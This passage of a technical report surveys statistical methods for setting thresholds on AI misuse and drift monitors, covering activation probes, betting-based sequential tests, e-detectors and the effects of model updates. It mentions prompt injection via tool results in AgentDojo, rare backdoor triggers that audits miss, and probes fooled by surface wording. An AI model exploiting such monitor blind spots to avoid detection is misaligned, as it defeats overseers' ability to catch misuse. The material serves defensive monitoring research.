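Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimised a weighted error rather than fixing a false-alarm rate. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so one extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. They had raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the probes missed too many. For their preferred type of probe, this change raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and lowered missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. They also tried a metric with hard limits on false alarms, but found its sudden jumps confusing. The paper does not give the thresholds of the probes deployed in Gemini.

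With this rule, the false-alarm rate depends partly on which attacks are in the validation data. Attacks that are harder to separate from ordinary prompts can shift the best threshold and so change the false-alarm rate, even if benign traffic stays the same. Kramár and colleagues also used the validation data to choose the best of 100 training runs for each type of probe, so the error measured on that data is likely to be too low. Their 8,283 benign validation prompts would be enough for a formal guarantee if they were independent and played no part in training or choosing the probe. Using the fourth-highest score as the threshold would then keep the false-alarm rate within 0.1% with 95% confidence.

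Research papers often report a third kind of threshold, which is set using the test data. For example, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) measures detection at a 1% false-positive rate on its benign test prompts. The rate is 1% by construction, because the same prompts determine the threshold. This works for comparing probes but not for deployment, where an operator has to fix the threshold before seeing the traffic it will be applied to.

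## What happens when the monitor runs continuously and keeps learning?

A monitor that runs continuously can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α if it uses a sequential test based on betting instead of repeating an ordinary test. This holds no matter how often the engineer checks the result. The detector can retrain after every observation, as long as it scores each observation before training on it.

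### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a team runs a valid 5% test every hour on fresh data. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The team could use a stricter level for each test, but keeping the risk to 5% over a year of hourly tests would require a level of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0006%. A permutation test needs at least 175,199 shuffles to reach that level, and the guarantee would still cover only that year.

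Many monitors check a rolling window after every observation, which can cause frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens when monitoring a language model that judges another model's answers. The judge repeatedly re-scored items that people had already labelled, and a z-test at the 5% level compared the recent gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the initial gap. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries. A betting test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% raised one on 3% of the same streams. These figures come from 60 streams per dataset and concern judges' scores, not activations.

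Li also tried a classical change detector with a threshold calibrated on 60 complete drift-free streams. It kept false alarms within 10%, but only for streams of the same length as those used for calibration. When Li switched to a slightly more lenient judge model, this detector detected the change in 8% of the assistant-answer streams, compared with 97% for the betting test.

Standard software can have the same problem. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran seven drift detectors from a public library at their default settings on 10,000 simulated streams. Within 2,500 stable observations, four of the seven had raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the streams.

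### Betting against the null hypothesis

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, treat monitoring as a game in which the engineer bets imaginary money that the live and reference data differ. The engineer starts with a wealth of 1 and plays one round for each new pair of activations:

1. Train a detector g on all the earlier pairs. Its output lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and is higher for activations that look live. Choose the fraction λ of the wealth to bet.
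2. Collect a new reference activation x and a new live activation y.
3. Calculate the payoff, g(y) − g(x), and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × payoff.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth is at least 1/α. Otherwise, add the pair to the training data.

The engineer fixed g before seeing x or y. If the null hypothesis is true, x and y are interchangeable, so a payoff of +0.4 is exactly as likely as a payoff of −0.4, and the average payoff is zero. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1 for any detector and any λ.

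Ville's inequality turns this into a false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the engineer stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/α. The expected wealth is still 1 after any number of rounds, because stopping a fair game does not change its average. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever there has been an alarm, so

1 ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm), or P(alarm) ≤ α.

This holds for any number of rounds, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is also at most α. The wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the engineer stops.

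The table follows five rounds with λ = 0.5. The untrained detector in round 1 gives every activation a score of 0.

| Round | Pairs used for training | g(x), reference | g(y), live | Payoff | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1–3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
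| 5 | 1–4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.86 |

At the 5% level, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. At the 0.1% level, the threshold is 1,000. If every later round goes as well as round 5, the wealth reaches the first threshold in round 13 and the second in round 24. A level 50 times stricter takes only 11 more rounds because the wealth grows exponentially.

The choice of λ affects only the test's power, but the effect is large. Suppose the payoff is +1 in 60% of rounds and −1 in the rest. With λ = 0.2, the wealth grows by about 2% per round and takes about 150 rounds to reach 20. With λ = 0.5, it shrinks by about 3% per round, even though most bets win. Shekhar and Ramdas use a rule that starts with λ = 0, raises it after wins, lowers it after losses and never lets it exceed 1/2.

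### Testing first and training afterwards

The monitor tests each pair with a detector trained on the earlier pairs, then adds that pair to the training data for the next detector. Unlike sample splitting, this doesn't require the engineer to set aside half of the live data for training. But the monitor tests the early pairs with a poorly trained detector, and the engineer can't retest them with a better one.

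The guarantee fails if the detector trains on a pair before betting on it. A classifier with thousands of inputs can fit any labels on a small sample, so it would win every bet. With a payoff of 1 and λ = 0.5, the wealth would grow by half each round and pass 20 in round 8, even if nothing had changed.

The engineer can change the layer, pooling rule or network at any time, even in response to earlier results, because the change affects only future bets. The engineer can also bet at all 32 layers at once and average the wealth. An average of fair games is fair, so this needs no further correction. The average reaches 20 once any single layer's wealth reaches 640. If that wealth grows by 40% per round, going from 20 to 640 takes about ten rounds.

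Each round needs a new reference activation, so a sample of 10,000 runs out after 10,000 rounds. If the engineer then reuses the sample, the payoffs can be positive on average even if nothing has changed, because the detector has already trained on those points.

### Kernel and classifier bets

Shekhar and Ramdas apply the method to the MMD, using a witness function learned from the earlier pairs as the detector. The test needs no shuffles, but its total computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds. For faint shifts, the expected time to detection is roughly proportional to 1/MMD², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the attack fraction therefore makes detection take about four times as long, as with the ordinary MMD test. Unlike with that test, the engineer does not have to guess the attack fraction in advance to choose a sample size.

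The false-alarm guarantee holds if, under the null hypothesis, swapping the reference and live activations in any round would not change the probability of the data. The data need not be exchangeable over time, so prompts can change from day to day if they change in the same way for both sources. This suits comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, but not comparing today's traffic with a sample from last month.

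*Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) replaces the witness with a classifier. In each round, the classifier guesses which of two equally likely sources an observation came from. The payoff can be +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, or it can depend on the classifier's confidence, so that an unsure guess wins or loses little. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any classifier, and the test is guaranteed to detect a difference eventually if the classifier does better than chance on average.

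Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on 802 photographs of faces. One source supplied happy, neutral and surprised faces, and the other supplied afraid, angry and disgusted ones. Their classifier test and the sequential kernel test both always detected the difference given enough photographs, but the classifier test needed fewer. In simulations, they compared their adaptive λ with betting everything on the classifier's probabilities. Betting everything worked better when the classifier used the true distributions, but worse when it had to learn them.

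Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, derives the fastest growth that any valid test can achieve. For each pair, the wealth is multiplied by

4 × P(x is reference) × P(y is live),

where both probabilities come from a classifier trained on earlier pairs. If both are 0.6, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.44. If both are 0.4, it falls by a factor of 0.64. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the classifier calls an activation "reference" with average probability a. For independent activations the expected multiplier is then 4a(1 − a), which is at most 1, so the bet is never favourable.

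With the ideal classifier, this test's wealth grows as fast in the long run as any valid test's can. A worse classifier slows that growth by the amount of its excess prediction loss, so the usual cross-entropy training objective is also the right one for detection. Ramdas allows the whole network to keep training during the test. In some of the experiments, though, the earlier kernel test raised its alarm sooner.

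For example, suppose 1% of live prompts are attacks unlike any benign prompt, and the classifier is ideal. Each attack roughly doubles the wealth, and each benign pair leaves it almost unchanged. The wealth passes 20 at the fifth attack, which comes after about 500 pairs on average, and passes 1,000 at the tenth. A real classifier would need longer because it has to learn from the first few attacks what an attack looks like.

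Continuous checking makes the test somewhat less sensitive. Ramdas considers shifts that get fainter as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps a good batch test's power roughly constant. When the data can take only finitely many values, the betting test's power against these shifts falls to zero.

### Ever raising a false alarm, or raising one rarely

A bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits an audit with a single verdict. It is less suitable for a monitor that runs for years, because the bettor can lose most of its wealth before anything changes. If the wealth has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold to reach an alarm threshold of 20.

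One remedy is to divide the initial wealth among bettors that start at different times. Farran gives the bettor that starts in round t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). The shares sum to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. But a bettor that starts in round 1,000 gets about a millionth of the total and has to multiply it by 20 million to raise an alarm at the 5% level, which takes 50 rounds at 40% growth per round.

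An e-detector gives every new bettor a full unit of wealth instead. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, raise an alarm when the detector's value M reaches 1/α. If M is the total wealth of all the bettors and they all make the same bets, then

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λₜ × payoffₜ), with M₀ = 0.

The engineer adds one unit per round, and the bets don't make money on average if nothing has changed. The expected total when an alarm is raised is therefore at most the expected number of rounds played. An alarm requires a total of at least 1/α, so the average run length is at least 1/α. With a threshold of 10,000, the bettor that starts in round 1,000 needs 28 rounds of 40% growth to raise an alarm. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that e-detectors gave the first proven control of average run length for many problems where the form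 of the distribution is unknown.

With a threshold of 20, a single bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while an e-detector is guaranteed only to run for an average of at least 20 rounds before its first one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the first, stronger guarantee often comes with a longer detection delay.

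A long average run length also doesn't rule out frequent early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm in round 1 half of the time and in round 1,999 the other half has an average run length of 1,000. The unit in which run length is counted matters too. If a service handles a million prompts a day and restarts its monitor after every alarm, an average run length of 10,000 prompts means about 100 false alarms a day.

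### Replacing the second stream with a calibration set

A deployed system often has a single live stream and a small set of trusted data, so the engineer cannot collect a new reference activation in every round. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, adapt the e-detector to this case. In an ideal game, the payoff would be the witness's score for the new observation minus its true average score on benign data. That average is unknown, so they estimate it from m calibration points z₁ to z_m:

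payoff = f(x) − (f(z₁) + … + f(z_m))/m.

The monitor reuses the same calibration points in every round. To choose the witness f, it estimates when the stream so far is most likely to have changed, then trains a logistic regression to separate the observations before that time from those after it.

The witness must not depend on the calibration set. Suppose it does, and f learns to give the calibration points an average score of 0.3 while new benign observations average 0.4. The payoff then averages +0.1 even when the distribution has not changed. If the payoff were exactly 0.1 in every round and λ were 0.5, a detector designed for an average run length of 300 would raise a false alarm in round 56.

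Zhou and colleagues call their method an asymptotic e-detector because they prove that the average run length is at least 1/α only in the limit as m grows. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the class of witnesses is simple enough for calibration averages to approach the true averages for all witnesses at once. It doesn't give the error for a particular m.

In the paper's simulations, which used calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 or 1,000 points, the average run length fell short of its target only with 10 points and a target of 10,000. It was generally close to the target with a learned witness and far above it with a fixed one. But the simulated data for the learned witness had only five dimensions, while activations have thousands.

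A fixed witness can have a high average time to a false alarm even when some calibration sets lead to early ones. In that simulation, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the mean of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. If a calibration set underestimates the mean benign score by that amount, the wealth in each bet grows by about 2% per round on average, and the expected total wealth passes 300 after about 100 rounds. If the set overestimates the mean, the monitor may run for a very long time without a false alarm. These long runs raise the average time, but they don't help an engineer whose calibration set underestimates the mean.

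Zhou and colleagues then tested 30 calibration points on real text and images:

| Stream | What changed | Fastest learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Concepts proposed by a language model |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes | The vendor updated the AI model | Ensemble and embeddings |

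The ensemble averages the concept-based detector with an embedding-based one. On the reviews and the clinical notes, the learned monitors detected the change faster than the practical fixed ones at the same intended run length. One fixed monitor for the reviews was slow even though it scored each review's similarity to a description of the actual change. This suggests that an engineer can predict a shift correctly and still choose a poor direction for detecting it.

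The embeddings came from small separate encoders and had 384 or 512 dimensions, so the experiments do not show how the method behaves on a monitored model's own activations. The shifts with known sizes were at least 36 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that make up 1% of traffic. In tests of the monitors based on embeddings and similar features, with 100 unchanged streams per setting, the observed run lengths were consistent with their targets or above them. For the monitor that uses concepts, Zhou and colleagues instead argue that the design itself controls false alarms, because the language model chooses concepts using only past observations.

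### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales don't need a second stream or an estimate of the benign average. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far, whereas the conformal p-values for single prompts compare each score with a fixed calibration set. If the stream is exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. Adding a little random noise to smooth out the steps between ranks turns them into independent p-values that are uniform between 0 and 1.

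The monitor then bets that the p-values are not uniform. Farran divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and bets more on the bins that contain more past p-values. Suppose there are ten bins, each starting with a count of 1, and four of the first ten p-values fall in the lowest bin. That bin now has 5 of the 20 counts, so its multiplier is 10 × 5/20 = 2.5. The multiplier for a bin with no p-values yet is 10 × 1/20 = 0.5. The ten multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair.

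Farran used this method to detect changes in how well a model's predicted probabilities matched outcomes. It raised false alarms on 3.8% of the simulated streams, below the 5% limit, and caught the change on all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread in stages. ADWIN, one of the library detectors, did better in this benchmark, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115, but it has no false-alarm guarantee for a stream of unlimited length.

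The signal also fades if the alarm doesn't come soon enough, because scores from after the change join the ranking and make new scores look less and less unusual. If the stream was abnormal from the start, the monitor has no change to detect unless the engineer begins the ranking with trusted data.

The usual version requires a score fixed in advance, and Zhou and colleagues used monitors of this kind as their fixed baselines. They also mention a weighted form, which can adapt the null hypothesis during monitoring and so change what counts as normal. This could help with benign drift in traffic, such as an expected change in the mix of users. A learned witness instead changes which differences the monitor detects.

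### Tolerating small changes

All the tests so far will detect a trivial difference if they can learn it and have enough data. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adds a tolerance ε, so that the test raises an alarm only when the difference is larger than the engineer will accept.

Their audit gives each prompt to a trusted model and to its current version, and a separate scorer rates both answers between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, turns the two ratings b and b′ into a bet. The wealth is multiplied by

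(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The tolerance limits the average difference that any permitted network could find. If the true difference is within this limit, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the wealth does not grow on average and Ville's inequality applies.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

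To choose a tolerance, they measured differences that an auditor might consider harmless. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038 between the toxicity distributions. With ε set to this value, the repeated division by e^ε reduces the wealth by a factor of about 4 million over 4,000 prompts. The test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks in every trial. The largest distance was 0.076, between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less often. With tolerances that high, the detection rate fell sharply.

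For one fine-tuned version, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 trials at each of two tolerances above the estimated true distance. A test with an exact 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least 3 alarms in 24 trials about 12% of the time, so chance could explain either result. The estimated distance may also have been too low, in which case these alarms were correct.

Richter and colleagues note that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 activates a backdoor, a sample of 4,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of including such a prompt.

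The audit uses ratings of the models' answers, but the same bet works with a bounded detector on activations. A tolerance would probably matter more there, because almost any update to a model changes its activations, even one that barely changes its behaviour. The engineer would have to measure how far apart harmless versions of the model are, at the same layer and with the same kind of detector, before choosing ε.

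## Which assumptions fail on real model activations?

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on real activations, because tokens from one conversation resemble each other, ordinary traffic changes from week to week, and developers update the model. Some of these failures produce false alarms in the strict sense, while others make the null hypothesis false, so the alarms are correct but unhelpful. A reference sample that already contains attacks instead hides the difference the monitor is meant to detect.

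### Tokens from the same conversation

A batch can contain thousands of tokens and still carry little information, because tokens from one conversation share a topic, a language and a writing style. Suppose a batch has n tokens, with m from each conversation. Each token's value along some direction has variance σ², and any two tokens from the same conversation have correlation ρ. The variance of the batch mean is then

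(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent tokens would give σ²/n, so the batch is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. This is its effective sample size. The table shows four ways to collect 2,000 tokens when ρ is 0.1.

| Conversations | Tokens from each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,053 |
| 20 | 100 | 183 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 |

Longer conversations hardly help. With 20 conversations, the effective size can never exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however many tokens each one contains.

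A test that treats the tokens from 20 conversations as independent underestimates the variance by a factor of 10.9. If the reference sample has the same structure, a 5% test along one fixed direction raises a false alarm about 55% of the time. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, even the corrected cutoff of 18.31 would give false alarms on more than 99% of unchanged batches. Shuffling individual tokens doesn't help, because it scatters each conversation over both samples and so makes the shuffled differences much smaller than the differences between real sets of conversations.

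The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that activations within a text are correlated over long distances. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, standardised a model's activations and averaged the dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, this correlation faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They attribute this to features that persist over long stretches of text, as a topic does. When they removed these features from the activations, the correlations fell.

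Keeping only every fiftieth token to reduce the dependence will work less well in deep layers. The correlation measure also averages over all activation directions. Correlation could be much higher than the average along a direction that encodes the topic, and a learned detector may well use such a direction.

The remedy is again to shuffle whole conversations, or to pool each one into a single vector. The number of conversations then limits how small the p-value can be. With two live conversations and ten reference ones, there are only 66 ways to choose which two are live, so the p-value cannot fall below about 1.5%, even if each conversation has 1,000 tokens. Conversations can also depend on one another. If one customer's script produces 15 of the 20 conversations in a batch, the engineer has to group the data by account, which leaves at most six independent units.

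### Counting false alarms per task

False alarms add up over an AI agent's steps, as they do over repeated checks of a response. If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 40%. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that dependence between steps could put this chance anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger a false alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one. More data on individual steps would not narrow this range.

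The engineer can instead set the threshold using the highest score from each benign task, much as Schirmer and colleagues used the lowest safety score in each response. This counts false alarms per task, the unit that matters to an operator, but reduces a task with 50 scored steps to one calibration value.

Gao audited activation monitors in four settings to see whether thresholds set this way would hold up:

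- Models Under Pressure, where the monitor looks for high-stakes prompts and each prompt is one unit.
- LASR, where it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. Each request is one unit.
- AgentDojo, where a Qwen2.5-7B agent reads a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. One unit is a task attempted ten times.
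- ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-records software and the monitor predicts task failure. One unit is a task template.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads activations with one that uses only the visible text and related information, and with a combination of the two. Gao fixed the thresholds before scoring the test data, using the order-statistic rule for conformal calibration to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be at most 5% or 10%. In the two agent settings, Gao also fixed the design before generating the test data. The table gives the results for the activation monitor.

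| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% limit | False alarms and detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors stayed within their limits but missed many positive cases, despite their high AUROCs. Adding activations to the visible text improved detection. At the 5% limit, the combined monitor detected 64% of high-stakes prompts, compared with 38% for the text-based monitor.

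On AgentDojo, a threshold set to limit false alarms to 10% produced 14 false alarms in 75 benign cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more would occur only about 0.17% of the time, even after accounting for chance variation in the calibration set. The test used different user tasks from the calibration data, and this difference in the benign cases probably explains the excess.

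The two AgentDojo thresholds were the second- and fifth-highest of the 100 calibration scores. No benign test case scored above the higher threshold, so all 14 false alarms fell between the thresholds, where we would expect about two cases. A cluster of similar benign tasks with nearly equal scores would produce this pattern.

More calibration data of the same kind would not correct such a mismatch. Separate thresholds for different kinds of task might, because at the 5% limit the text-based monitor raised false alarms on 14.3% of benign cases in the Slack tasks but only 2.7% overall. However, a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 benign units per group, or 236 for AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and there were only 100.

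ST-WebAgentBench had 23 calibration units, too few for even one threshold, since a 10% limit requires at least 29. The test set had 2,237 scored steps, but steps are not independent units. The only safe threshold was infinite, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao counts this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

The audit also shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases under an alarm policy. A second AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. It detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. These detection rates are provisional because 38 cases is below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

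The result also depends on the unit of analysis. When Gao kept only one attempt per task and recalibrated, the text-based monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was kept. An operator who runs each task once cannot rely on a threshold or detection rate measured over ten attempts.

### When ordinary traffic changes

New users, languages and topics can easily set off correct but unhelpful alarms. Suppose 10% of the reference prompts are in Spanish, and the share rises to 15% after a launch in Mexico. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, a test that can recognise Spanish will detect the change more than 90% of the time. A better-trained detector makes the problem worse because it finds such changes sooner.

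Both benign and malicious use change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the miss rate of a fixed text-based jailbreak detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

One remedy is a matched reference, in which the engineer groups prompts, for example by language, and draws reference prompts in the same proportions as the live batch. The test is valid if the live and reference prompts are exchangeable within each language and the engineer shuffles labels only within languages. A change in the mix of languages then cannot raise the false-alarm rate.

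If there are too few prompts to draw a matched sample, the engineer can weight the reference. Each reference prompt gets a weight equal to its group's share of live traffic divided by its share of the reference. In the example, Spanish prompts get a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 and the others get 0.85/0.90 = 0.94. With weights w, the reference is worth about

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

equally weighted prompts. That is 973 out of 1,000 here, so little is lost. But if Spanish prompts make up 1% of the reference and 20% of live traffic, ten prompts each get a weight of 20 and the effective size falls to 215. If the reference contains no Spanish at all, no weighting can fix it.

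Neither method can adjust for a difference that the engineer didn't record. Using more groups helps, but ten languages and twenty topics make 200 groups, which leaves an average of five prompts per group in a batch of 1,000. Matching can also remove real evidence. If an attacker sends many chemistry questions that each look ordinary, only the number of them is unusual, and matching the reference by topic removes that difference.

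Another approach is to accept that the distribution has changed and ask whether the change does any harm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend two separate tests for medical prediction models. The first asks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second asks whether a performance measure such as accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, so its null hypothesis is

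(performance before) − (performance now) ≤ τ.

The earlier tolerance test for model behaviour also ignores small differences, but here the tolerance is in units that matter to a doctor. The second test needs correct answers for recent cases, and those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. For a misuse monitor, people would have to review a sample of live prompts. If 1% of traffic were malicious, a random sample of 500 prompts would contain only about five attacks.

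Users who learn what triggers an alarm and change their prompts in response also break exchangeability, because later prompts then depend on earlier verdicts.

### Harder questions and alarming words

Benign prompts can shift the activations just by being harder than the reference prompts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, studied this with "quirky" models. It fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, which included Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name from another set, which included Bob. It trained the detectors on easy Alice-type questions as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether they could detect Bob-type behaviour among hard questions.

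One dataset asks whether a city's population is above a given number. At layer 16, activations for normal hard questions were clearly separated from those for easy ones along the direction with the second-largest variation. EleutherAI suggests that this direction may track city size, since smaller cities count as harder. On a text-sentiment dataset, hard and easy examples were not visibly separated at the same layer.

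Difficulty may not be the only cause of the shift, because the hard questions also used different names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a later study of similar data, reports that the correct answer was "true" for every easy normal question about population and for none of the hard ones. The shift may therefore partly reflect the answers. A monitor would raise an alarm in either case.

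EleutherAI's simplest successful detector scored each prompt by how far its activation was from the average trusted activation, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Its average AUROC was 0.87, and on the population questions it was 1.000. The AUROC compares hard anomalous questions with hard normal ones, so it could be perfect even if a threshold set on the easy questions flagged every hard normal question.

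No detector worked well across all the models and tasks. A method that could use the whole unlabelled test set averaged 0.94 on Mistral-7B, but Johnston and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding hard benign questions to the reference would reduce the problem. This isn't always possible, because people may not be able to confirm that the model behaved normally on questions they can't answer themselves.

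Some detectors respond to wording rather than meaning. The original quirky datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type, with different names in the trusted and test data, detection improved only on modular addition and often became much worse on the other datasets.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in probes for malicious prompts. They trained probes on the last token's activations in seven open models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but simple word-count classifiers usually scored above 95% too. The probes raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of ordinary requests from a new dataset. They also missed most malicious prompts from two other new datasets.

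Three further tests show what the probes had learned:

- The researchers rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping the phrasing, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.
- When the researchers then paraphrased these harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%.
- On safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, false-positive rates were between 40% and 80%.

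A probe that relies on such cues can still meet its false-alarm limit while benign traffic stays the same, but small changes in that traffic have a large effect on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of benign prompts contain alarming technical words and the probe flags 60% of them. These prompts add 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. If a new coding product raises their share to 5%, they add 3 points. Training and calibrating on more prompts of this kind helps, but only with the cues the engineer has thought of.

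### After a model update

A model update changes the activations, which makes the old reference sample invalid. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how updates affect frozen probes. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model and retested the same probes. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

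The two main types of update were quantisation and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantisation stores the model's weights, and sometimes its activations, less precisely to save memory. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
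| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal-information probes but only 8% for refusal probes. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal information differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The new activations usually still contained the information, since probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them, where repair meant recovering half the lost AUROC or returning above 0.70.

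None of these figures is a false-alarm rate at the old threshold. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC doesn't change, but a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 3.4% if the scores are normally distributed. An operator who repairs a probe still has to reset its threshold using benign prompts.

A two-sample test is even more sensitive than a probe. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations along one fixed direction would barely affect a probe, but a 5% test with 1,000 activations in each sample would detect it about 92% of the time. Even quantisation that leaves probes almost unchanged could therefore trigger an alarm on most batches. The small errors left by Duan's map could also trigger alarms if the engineer compared mapped activations with the old reference. Running the stored reference prompts through the new model is safer, and benign replay already requires it. However,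 the engineer must keep users' prompts to do this, which a privacy policy may forbid. Rerunning the prompts also covers only the activations on the prompts. The new model writes different responses, so the engineer has to generate those again.

Some monitors are meant to detect changes in the model, and their designers must decide which changes deserve an alarm. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compares three measures of how far a model's representations have moved. Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs and gives most weight to the main directions of variation. Shesha, Raju's own measure, checks whether pairs of inputs keep the same order when ranked by distance.

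Raju counted an alarm as false if the model's accuracy on a sentiment task had fallen by less than 1%. By this definition, Procrustes raised false alarms in 44% of cases, and Shesha and CKA in 7.3%. A chart in the same paper, based on 124 cases, shows lower rates of 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. This report would count these alarms as correct, because the representations had changed, even though the changes did little harm to performance on one task.

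The gap between the measures probably comes largely from their scales, and calibrating their thresholds would remove most of it. For one very small change, Procrustes measured 1.5% drift and Shesha 0.04%, so a threshold that suits one is wrong for the other. With each threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, Shesha detected 90% of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85%.

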